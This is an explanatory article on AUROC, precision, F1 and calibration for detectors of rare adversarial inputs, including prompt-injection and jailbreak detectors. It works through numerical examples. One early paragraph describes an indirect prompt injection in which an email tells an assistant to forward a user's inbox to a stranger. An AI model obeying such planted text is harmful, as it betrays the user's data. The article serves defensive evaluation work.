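# AUROC and the Detection of Rare Adversarial Perturbations

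## Detectors, scores and rare attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make a machine learning model err or misbehave. A detector is a separate system that gives each input a score, with higher scores indicating a more likely attack. Researchers commonly summarise a detector's quality with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A detector that scores every attacked input above every benign one has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores inputs at random has an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, which is convenient because their true frequency is usually unknown. The same property makes AUROC easy to misread, because almost every input that a detector receives in use is benign.

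### Adversarial perturbations in images and text

The classic example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to fool GoogLeNet, a neural network that names the object in a picture. They computed whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would push the network towards error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. That amount matched the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The network's answer nevertheless changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Goodfellow and colleagues explained that a network sums contributions from a very large number of pixel values, so many changes too small to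 see can add up to a large change in the output.

Some image attacks are plainly visible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes one in which researchers misled systems that read road signs by putting black and white stickers on the signs. A driver would notice the stickers and still recognise the sign.

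Text is made of separate words and characters, so an attacker cannot alter it by tiny amounts, as with pixels, and has to add or rewrite words. Suppose a person asks an assistant built on a large language model to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the person's request and the planted sentence as one run of text, and it may act on both. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than from the user. In the narrow sense common in image research, an adversarial perturbation leaves the input looking much the same to a person. A planted instruction often does not meet that condition, but it poses the same problem for a detector, and the broader sense of the term covers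 both.

### From a score to an alarm

Detectors compute their scores in very different ways. One detector in Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, represents each image as a mixture of standard patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among normal images they account for. Attacked images have unusually large and erratic weights on the patterns that account for the least variation, so the variance of those weights can serve as the score. Detectors for text are more often language models trained on examples of benign and malicious prompts.

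Whatever produces the score, the operator picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for every input that scores at or above it. The response to an alarm depends on the system. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, describes a filter in front of a language model that blocks suspicious inputs and forwards the rest. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) studies a detector that scores the record of an AI agent's whole session after the agent has finished its task, and an alarm sends the session to a human analyst.

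In both arrangements, the detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm over a benign input. False alarms are easy to underrate. As Shire and Kim point out, a user whose harmless request a language model refuses can sometimes rephrase it, whereas a block at the filter is final and the request never reaches the model. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Reducing both errors together requires a detector whose scores better separate attacks from benign inputs.

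### A million inputs, a thousand attacks

Suppose, for example, that the scores of benign inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacked inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The two curves overlap, so some benign inputs get more suspicious scores than some attacked ones. Real scores rarely fit normal distributions this well, but with these curves anyone can check every figure using a standard table.

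The detector receives a million inputs, and 1,000 of them carry an attack. The attack rate, also called the prevalence or base rate, is therefore 0.1%. This rate is an assumption. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of agent sessions, and Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin their survey of web pages, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by noting that the prevalence of such attacks remains unclear. Still, a ratio of 999 benign inputs to one attack is not extreme for a detection problem. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett describe ratios of about a hundred to one as common in fraud detection and mention applications where the ratio exceeds a million to one.

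Now set the threshold at 1, halfway between the two means. About 84.1% of the attacked scores lie at or above it, and so do about 15.9% of the benign scores. Applied to the million inputs, these shares give four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 841 true positives (TP) | 159 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 158,497 false positives (FP) | 840,503 true negatives (TN) | 999,000 |

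"Positive" here means attacked and "negative" means benign, with no judgement about which is good.

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacked inputs that raise an alarm, TP / (TP + FN), which is 0.841 here. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, FP / (FP + TN), which is 0.159. Each rate uses a single row of the table. Precision, which uses a column, is the share of alarms that are real attacks, TP / (TP + FP). It is about 0.005, or roughly one real attack in every 190 alarms.

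F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or about 0.010 in the example. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, (TP + TN) divided by the total, or 84.1% in the example. It equals the TPR here only because the threshold is halfway between the two curves, which makes the detector equally reliable on both classes.

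With its threshold at 1, the detector has an accuracy of 84.1%, which is lower than that of a detector that never raises an alarm. The latter gets all 999,000 benign inputs right and all 1,000 attacks wrong, for an accuracy of 99.9%. Provost and Fawcett used this same ratio of 999 to 1 to show how accuracy breaks down when one class is rare. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and benign inputs, the first detector would still score 84.1%, while the one that never raises an alarm would score 50%.

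Raising the threshold step by step shows where a preference for accuracy leads:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy at a 0.1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |

Accuracy rises as the detector catches fewer attacks, and it peaks at a threshold near 4.45, where the detector catches about seven of the thousand attacks and raises about four false alarms. It then makes three more correct decisions in a million than a detector that never raises an alarm, so tuning this detector for accuracy would in effect switch it off.

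### The ROC curve

The TPR and FPR columns of that table give points on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Radar engineers developed the curve during the Second World War to judge how well a receiver picked out enemy objects, which explains the name. The curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis, both from 0 to 1, with a point for every possible threshold.

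When the threshold is so high that no input reaches it, both rates are 0 and the curve is at the bottom left corner. As the threshold comes down, the example's curve first rises steeply, because attacked inputs have most of the highest scores. At threshold 2, the detector catches half of the attacks and raises an alarm on 2.3% of the benign inputs. The curve then bends to the right. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 catches only another 14% of the attacks, while the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm goes from 16% to 50%. When the threshold is so low that every input raises an alarm, the curve ends at the top right corner.

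A perfect detector's curve would pass through the top left corner, where the detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms. The curve of a detector that scores inputs at random stays near the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The threshold an operator uses determines one point on the curve, called the operating point.

AUROC is the area under the whole curve. The plot is a square with sides of length 1, so the area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under a perfect curve is 1. The detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.92, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The attack rate doesn't affect the curve, so the AUROC is the same whether 1,000 or 500,000 of the million inputs are attacked.

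### Why researchers took up AUROC

When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detectors of adversarial images in 2016, they explained in an appendix that they would not report accuracy because it depends on a threshold. The right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms, which a researcher publishing a detector cannot know. AUROC avoids the choice by covering every threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a companion paper on detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs, adds that when one class is rare, a model that always guesses the common class can reach a high and misleading accuracy.

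A measure can have one of these defects without the other. The TPR at a fixed threshold depends on the threshold but not on the attack rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no threshold but changes with the attack rate. AUROC depends on neither, which explains much of its appeal.

In the same appendix, Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is "not ideal" when the two classes have greatly differing base rates, which they noted can happen in practice, so they also reported AUPRC. Their own experiments did not test this case. They give 50% as the AUPRC of a detector that guesses, which is the value for a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean images. On such sets, the detector based on the variance of pattern weights had an AUROC of 100% against perturbations made in one large step, and between 92.4% and 100% against perturbations built up in many small steps.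 A footnote gives a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which 90% or more counts as excellent. The detector in the worked example would also be rated excellent on this scale, despite its 158,497 false alarms.

The use of AUROC spread faster than the warning that it can mislead when base rates differ. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) listed AUROC among the established metrics for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described it as the typical choice when a study needs a threshold-free measure, and repeated the warning.

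Evaluations of detectors for language models still use AUROC, often alongside a second measure. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) both add the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because benign inputs far outnumber attacks in real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions. It keeps AUROC as a measure of how well scores separate the two classes, but argues that AUROC does not indicate protection at the low false positive rates that user-facing systems require.

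The test sets are still far from the conditions of use. Among eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or malfunctioning agents, Abbasi and colleagues found none that varied the share of attacks or other anomalies in the test set. Where a test set contained both normal and anomalous samples, that share was between 16% and 86%. AUROC does not depend on the attack rate, so a score from a test set with many attacks should carry over to traffic with few. However, it does not show what fraction of alarms will be real at a given attack rate. One of Abbasi and colleagues' own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 0.076 at an attack rate of 2%.

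## AUROC as a measure of ranking

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, and it is also the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. A test set of eight inputs shows why these two quantities are equal.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a detector gives three attacked inputs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and five benign inputs the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing every attacked input with every benign one gives 15 pairs. In the table below, each row is an attacked input and each column is a benign one. A 1 means the attacked input has the higher score, a 0 means the benign input does, and ½ marks the one tie.

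| Attacked score | Benign 0.7 | Benign 0.4 | Benign 0.3 | Benign 0.2 | Benign 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries sum to 12.5, so the AUROC is 12.5/15, or 0.833. This is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input outscores a randomly chosen benign one (12/15), plus half the chance that the two tie (half of 1/15). A tie counts half because breaking it with a coin toss would put the attacked input first half the time. Prati and Johari (2026) build AUROC from the same comparisons in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. With only three attacks, 0.833 is a very rough estimate of how the detector would rank other inputs.

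The sum, 12.5, is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. AUROC is U divided by the product of the two class sizes, a link that *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) credits to Hanley and McNeil (1982).

The statistic can also be computed from ranks, without comparing every pair. The eight scores get ranks from 1 for the lowest to 8 for the highest, and the two tied inputs each get the average of their places, 4.5. The attacked inputs then have ranks 8, 6 and 4.5, which add up to 18.5. Subtracting 6, the smallest total that three inputs can have (1 + 2 + 3), gives 12.5 again. This saves little work on eight inputs, but a million inputs with a thousand attacks among them form 999 million pairs, and one sort replaces all those comparisons.

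### The same count as an area

The table's rows are the attacked inputs, with scores increasing from top to bottom, and its columns are the benign inputs, with scores decreasing from left to right. In this order, the table matches the layout of the ROC plot. Each row covers a third of the vertical axis and each column a fifth of the horizontal axis, so each cell has an area of 1/15.

The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above 0.9. As the threshold drops past each score, the curve moves up one row if the input was attacked, because the TPR rises by a third, or right one column if the input was benign, because the FPR rises by a fifth.

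| Threshold | Input reached | FPR | TPR | Area added under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | attacked | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | benign | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| 0.6 | attacked | 1/5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | one of each | 2/5 | 1 | 2.5/15 |
| 0.3 | benign | 3/5 | 1 | 3/15 |
| 0.2 | benign | 4/5 | 1 | 3/15 |
| 0.1 | benign | 1 | 1 | 3/15 |

The area grows only when the curve moves right, past a benign input. The curve's height, in rows, is then the number of attacked inputs that score higher than that benign input, so each column adds exactly the cells that hold a 1. At 0.4 the threshold reaches an attacked and a benign input together, so the curve moves diagonally up and right and cuts a cell in half. The total is 12.5/15, as before. The same reasoning works for any number of inputs, because the staircase always has the 1s below it and the 0s above it.

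When scores vary continuously, the steps become too small to see and the sum becomes an integral, which Sameni (2025) works out in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. Write f(t) for the density of benign scores at t. As the threshold passes t, the curve moves right by an amount proportional to f(t), and its height is TPR(t). The area is therefore

AUROC = ∫ TPR(t) f(t) dt

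TPR(t) is the chance that a random attacked input scores above t, and the integral averages this chance over the scores of benign inputs. That average is the chance that a random attacked input outscores a random benign one.

Adding up the table by rows instead of columns gives another formula for AUROC. The row for the attack at 0.6 contains a single 0, because one of the five benign inputs scores higher, so the FPR with the threshold at 0.6 is 0.2. With the threshold at 0.9 the FPR is 0, and at 0.4 it is 0.3 if the tie counts half. The average of the three is 0.167, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.167 = 0.833. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that in general, for scores without ties, AUROC is 1 minus the average FPR, with the threshold placed at the score of each attacked input in turn.

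AUROC is easiest to apply to a detector in use when stated in terms of false alarms. The highest threshold that catches a particular attack is that attack's score. At that threshold, some share of the benign inputs will also raise alarms. Averaged over all attacks, that share is 1 minus the AUROC.

### An AUROC of 0.921

In the earlier example of a million inputs, the two bell curves have means of 0 (benign) and 2 (attacked) and a standard deviation of 1. Take a random attacked score and subtract a random benign score. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal. Here its mean is 2 and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The attacked input ranks higher whenever the difference is positive, which gives

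AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Ties have no effect, because two continuous scores are almost never exactly equal. The general formula, which Sameni also gives, divides the distance between the two means by the square root of the sum of the two variances.

An attack in this example therefore has, on average, 7.9% of the benign inputs ranked above it, or about 78,600 of the 999,000. The median attack, with a score of 2, has only about 22,700 above it. The average is much higher because of the lowest-scoring attacks. About 23 of the thousand attacks score below 0, and each of those has more than half of the benign inputs above it.

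AUROC gives every place in this order the same weight. McDermott and colleagues define a ranking mistake as a benign input placed immediately above an attacked one, and prove that correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount. In the set of eight inputs, the only such mistake is the benign 0.7 above the attacked 0.6, and swapping them adds one cell, or 1/15. Among the million inputs, a swap adds one part in 999 million, whether it moves an attack from 101st place to 100th or from 600,001st to 600,000th. An analyst who has time to check only the top hundred inputs finds one more attack after the first swap but gains nothing from the second.

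### Changing the scores but not their order

Each entry in the table of pairs depends only on which of two scores is higher, so new scores in the same order, with the same ties, produce the same AUROC. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists as a key property that applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores changes neither the ROC curve nor the area under it. Examples of such functions are taking the logarithm of positive scores and dividing every score by ten.

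Because AUROC depends only on how a detector's scores rank the examples, it is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores come in different units. For example, one detector may output the variance of a set of weights and another a probability from a language model, and their AUROCs can be compared without converting either score.

Dividing the eight scores by ten gives 0.09, 0.07, 0.06 and so on, which leaves the AUROC at 0.833 but changes the detector's decisions at a fixed threshold. With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught two of the three attacks and raised one false alarm. With the new scores, it never raises an alarm at that threshold. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *LxCIM*, describe this trade-off for rank-based measures in general. Rescaling does not affect these measures, but their results are hard to relate to a model's decisions until someone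 chooses a threshold.

The function must be strictly increasing, because a function that is flat in places turns different scores into ties. Rounding the original eight scores to whole numbers puts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 at 1 and the other five at 0. The attacked input then scores higher in 8 pairs, ties in 6 and scores lower in 1, so the AUROC falls to 11/15, or 0.733. This equals the balanced accuracy at that threshold, which is the average of the TPR (2/3) and the share of benign inputs that raise no alarm (4/5). The AUROC of a detector that outputs only yes or no always equals its balanced accuracy, and it describes a single operating point because the outputs contain no finer ranking.

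### What a new attack rate does to the scores

Many detectors output a number between 0 and 1, and it is tempting to read that number as the probability that an input carries an attack. But this probability depends on how common attacks are. Bayes' rule gives it most simply in the form of odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds of attack at score s = [attack rate / (1 − attack rate)] × [density of s among attacked inputs / density of s among benign inputs]

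The first factor is the same for every input, and the second, the likelihood ratio, depends on the score but not on the attack rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so changing the attack rate adds the same constant to every input's log-odds and leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, derives the equivalent result for the odds, which are all multiplied by the same positive number. Choi limits the result to the true probabilities, so it does not guarantee that a trained model's scores are good. Choi also requires the kinds of input within each class to stay the same. If attackers switch to a different kind of attack, even the true order can change.

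In the worked example, the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(2s − 2), so the log-odds of an attack are 2s − 2 + ln(attack rate / (1 − attack rate)). The logarithm is 0 when half the inputs carry an attack and about −6.91 when one in a thousand does. The next table lists the corresponding probabilities.

| Score | Probability of attack at a 50% attack rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 0.14% | 0.014% |
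| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% |
| 4.453 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 50.0% |

The probabilities rise from top to bottom in every column, so an operator could use any of the three as the detector's score and get an AUROC of 0.921. But a probability threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a different score in each column. When half the inputs carry an attack, an input with a score of 1 has a 50% chance of carrying one. When attacks are one in a thousand, that chance is 0.1%, the same as for an unscored input, because a score of 1 is equally common in both classes.

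At that attack rate, an input must score about 4.45 to have an even chance of being an attack. Raising an alarm only above that score produces the fewest total errors, which is why accuracy peaked there, even though the detector catches just 0.7% or so of the attacks. The detector still ranks attacks above clean inputs exactly as well as it did on balanced data.

Minimising the number of errors makes sense only if a missed attack is as harmful as a false alarm. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical decision tools, derives the best probability threshold from the relative harm of the two errors. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 101. In the worked example, this threshold is a score of about 2.15, where the detector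 catches 44% of attacks and raises alarms on 1.6% of benign inputs. The AUROC is 0.921 regardless of how harmful each error is.

An operator who knows the attack rates in the test data and in deployment can correct the probabilities, since the two rates determine the constant. Flores and colleagues make this correction in their evaluation before applying the threshold. They point out that it requires scores that are meaningful as probabilities. Operators of attack detectors also seldom know the attack rate in deployment.

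A similar shift can arise in training. Developers with few examples of attacks often make each one count w times, to stop the model from ignoring them. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) discusses an identity by Elkan, under which this weighting adds ln w to an ideal model's log-odds for every input. With one attack per 999 benign inputs, a weight of 999 would cancel the −6.91 exactly, and the model would output the probabilities in the 50% column. In practice, subtracting ln w afterwards can fail to restore the true probabilities, because the weights have little effect on a model flexible enough to fit its training data without them.

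### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the inputs with a score near 0.7 carry an attack. Prati and Johari treat calibration, ranking and the quality of decisions at a threshold as three separate things to measure. A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still fail at ranking. If 0.1% of inputs carry an attack, a detector that gives every input a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Flores and colleagues mention the equivalent in weather forecasting, a forecast that gives the same long-run frequency every day.

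Dividing well-calibrated scores by ten ruins their calibration but doesn't change the AUROC. Flores and colleagues conclude that AUROC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the scores would perform, which can be much better than how the model's actual scores perform. Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the model. Platt scaling passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, which normally preserves their order and therefore the AUROC. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can merge neighbouring scores into ties and change the AUROC slightly. Both methods need labelled examples of attacks.

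Detectors of AI-generated images provide a large practical test of how far ranking and decisions can diverge. Their positives are synthetic images rather than attacked inputs, but they also use a score and a threshold. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.43 million images, some real and some from 42 image generators. They used AUROC as their main measure, but also tested the detectors they had trained on this collection at the default threshold of 0.5.

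A detector called LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 but a recall of only 12% on the hardest images, which Gushchin and colleagues had chosen so that real and synthetic ones closely resembled each other. Recall was low because the detector gave almost all images of both kinds a score below the threshold of 0.5. It also raised false alarms on fewer than 0.05% of the real images, so 0.5 might be a sensible threshold for a website that receives few synthetic images, but the AUROC doesn't show whether it is.

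The choice of measure also affected which detector looked best. DMID had the highest AUROC on these images, 0.92, but the fifth-highest F1, 0.63. UFD had the highest F1, 0.70, and EFFORT was second with 0.68, even though EFFORT raised false alarms on 59% of the real images. Across the detectors, the rank correlation between AUROC and F1 was 0.35, where 1 means both measures put the detectors in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

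This disagreement is partly due to F1. Gushchin and colleagues weighted the two classes equally, which makes F1 equal to 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR). A detector that raised an alarm on every image would have a TPR and an FPR of 1, giving it an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than DMID's.

Scores can also shift for some kinds of input and not for others. Gushchin and colleagues sorted images into five groups by a measure of how attractive they were, and averaged the results of 16 detectors. AUROC within each group was between 0.76 and 0.77, but from the least to the most attractive group, the false positive rate rose from 8.8% to 16.0% and the share of synthetic images missed fell from 58.4% to 45.0%. More attractive images got higher scores whether they were real or synthetic, so the same threshold flagged a larger share of them as synthetic.

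Choosing a threshold from data is better than accepting a default of 0.5, but it can go wrong too. *RankShift* (2026) presents a method for finding anomalies in computer logs. On the Thunderbird logs, the method had an AUROC of 0.983 but detected only 21.3% of the anomalies at a threshold meant to limit the FPR to 5%. Sameni shows that the area under a ROC curve through a given operating point is at most 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR). With an AUROC of 0.983 and a TPR of 0.213, the FPR was therefore at most about 2.2%, so the threshold was at least twice as strict as intended. By the same bound, a threshold with an actual FPR of 5% would have detected at least 66% of the anomalies.

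## Why the attack rate drops out of the ROC curve

### Two rates with separate denominators

At a threshold of 1, the detector in the example of a million inputs catches 841 of the 1,000 attacks and raises alarms on 158,497 of the 999,000 benign inputs. Suppose attacks become a hundred times as numerous but stay the same in kind. The detector now receives 100,000 attacks, catches about 84,100 of them and misses about 15,900. Every count of attacked inputs has grown by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

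TPR = (100 × TP) / (100 × TP + 100 × FN) = TP / (TP + FN) = 0.841

The FPR is calculated only from benign inputs, so it remains 0.159. If the benign traffic is multiplied by some factor, that factor also cancels in FP / (FP + TN), and the TPR stays the same. Attacked and benign traffic can change by different factors, so the attack rate can take any value strictly between 0% and 100% without changing the TPR or the FPR.

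Each threshold gives one point on the ROC curve. Changing the attack rate changes neither coordinate of that point, so the curve and the area under it stay the same.

Counting pairs gives the same result. In the earlier set of three attacked and five benign inputs, the attacked input won 12.5 of the 15 pairs. With three copies of every benign input, it wins 37.5 of 45, so the AUROC is still 0.833. In *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts (2013) tripled every negative example in a ranked list of their own and got exactly the same ROC curve, but a lower precision-recall curve. Precision drops because tripling the benign inputs also triples the false alarms. In the original eight inputs, a threshold of 0.6 catches two attacks and raises one false alarm, for a precision of 2/3. After the tripling, there are three false alarms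 and the precision is 2/5.

Real traffic contains new inputs rather than copies, so the measured true and false positive rates vary slightly by chance from one sample to the next. The underlying rates stay the same as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones.

### Measures that mix the two classes

The denominator of precision, TP + FP, adds attacked inputs to benign ones, so a factor that multiplies only one class does not cancel. To see how much this matters, keep the 1,000 attacks from the example and reduce the benign inputs to a random 1,000, which makes a balanced test set. The detector still catches 841 attacks and misses 159, but it now raises only about 159 false alarms. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives

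- 1,682 / (1,682 + 159 + 159) = 0.841 on the balanced set
- 1,682 / (1,682 + 158,497 + 159) = 0.010 at a 0.1% attack rate.

The TPR, the FPR and the attack rate together determine all the measures of this kind. With π for the attack rate,

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR + π)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether an input carries an attack and whether it raises an alarm. It is 1 when every decision is right and 0 when alarms are unrelated to attacks. If q is the share of all inputs that raise an alarm, then

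MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

The next table applies these formulas to the example at threshold 1.

| Measure | 50% attack rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| FPR | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Accuracy | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Precision | 0.841 | 0.371 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| F1 | 0.841 | 0.515 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
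| MCC | 0.683 | 0.489 | 0.183 | 0.059 |

Accuracy is steady here only because the threshold happens to be 1. Accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs passed, weighted by how common each kind of input is. At threshold 1 both shares are 0.841, so the weights make no difference. At threshold 2 the shares are 0.500 and 0.977, and accuracy rises from 73.9% on a balanced set to 97.7% at a 0.1% attack rate.

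Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sorted 22 measures by whether they change with the share of positives when the TPR and FPR are fixed. Eleven of the 22 do, including accuracy, precision, F1, MCC and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. In one example, a detector has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. When half the cases are positive, its F1 is 0.842, its MCC 0.704 and its kappa 0.700. When only 0.1% are positive, these three scores drop to 0.016, 0.074 and 0.014, but accuracy is 0.900 instead of 0.850. The detector would seem to have improved if judged by accuracy alone and to have collapsed if judged by F1 alone, although its behaviour on each class had not changed.

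### Steady measures that need a threshold

Because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, it is tempting to credit ranking for its indifference to the attack rate. But several measures that depend on a threshold are equally indifferent once that threshold is fixed:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Youden's J = TPR − FPR

G-mean = √[TPR × (1 − FPR)]

In the example, the three measures are 0.841, 0.683 and 0.841 at every attack rate. None of their formulas contains π, because each formula combines two rates, and each rate is a count divided by the size of its own class.

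Average precision, a common way to compute AUPRC, depends only on the order of the inputs, but it still changes with the attack rate. Baygin and colleagues drew 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated each negative 99 times to make a second test set in which 1% of the cases were positive. The AUROC was 0.866 on both sets, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

Computing error rates within each class therefore removes the attack rate, and using the ranking removes the choice of threshold. AUROC does both.

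| | Needs a threshold | Needs no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every attack rate | TPR, FPR, balanced accuracy, Youden's J, G-mean | AUROC |
| Changes with the attack rate | Accuracy, precision, F1, MCC | AUPRC |

When the attack rate changes, the measures in the top left cell keep their values only if the operator keeps the threshold fixed. If the operator resets it to minimise total errors, the threshold moves from 1 on balanced traffic to about 4.45 at a 0.1% attack rate, and balanced accuracy falls from 0.841 to 0.504. Choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's J avoids this, because J does not depend on the attack rate. In the example, that threshold is 1 at every attack rate.

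Youden's J is also useful for counting. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, plots the share of cases a grader marks as positive against the true share. The plot is a straight line that starts at the FPR and has slope J. For the example detector, raising the attack rate from zero to 0.1% raises the share of inputs that trigger an alarm from 15.87% to 15.93%. For a perfect detector, that share would rise from 0% to 0.1%.

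### Simulations at different ratios

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated the effect for biologists, who often look for a few positives among many negatives. Each test set had 10,000 instances, of which 5,000, 1,000 or 100 were positive. Negative scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Positive scores came from one with the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, to represent a poor, middling or good classifier. Richardson and colleagues ran each of the nine combinations 1,000 times.

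For each classifier, the median AUROC was the same at all three ratios. The formula for two normal distributions gives AUROCs of 0.638, 0.760 and 0.856 for the three classifiers. AUPRC changed greatly with the ratio, as did the AUPRC of random guessing. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, F1 and MCC also changed but the G-mean did not, as one would expect if normalising within each class makes a metric independent of the ratio.

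In a related simulation, Richardson and colleagues found that precision at a single point on the ROC curve, with the same TPR and FPR, was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They dispute some researchers' view that such gaps show the ROC curve hides poor performance, because precision can be computed from the TPR, the FPR and the ratio of the classes.

The simulated AUROC could hardly have changed, because the scores of each class came from the same distribution at every ratio. The outcome was less predictable when Richardson and colleagues used real data. They took the scores of Paragraph, a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target, and randomly added or removed negatives. The average AUROC again stayed the same, while AUPRC changed.

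Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, computed four measures for every combination of TPR and FPR rather than for a few classifiers, first with equal classes and then with 5% anomalies. AUROC did not change. For a single pair of rates it reduces to balanced accuracy, so this follows from the cancellation. AUPRC fell by at least 0.2 over most of the range and by up to 0.4 in places. It stayed relatively stable only where the detector caught nearly all anomalies and raised very few false alarms. F1 also changed strongly. MCC moved towards the middle of its scale, which made good and bad detectors harder to tell apart.

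Hermary and colleagues also scored cases at random, 100 times at each ratio from 99 positives per negative to 99 negatives per positive. The average AUROC was about 0.5 throughout. MCC was equally steady, which may help to explain its reputation for coping with imbalance. Random alarms have equal TPR and FPR, so the TPR − FPR term in the MCC formula is zero, and so is MCC, whatever the attack rate. For any detector better than chance, MCC does depend on the attack rate.

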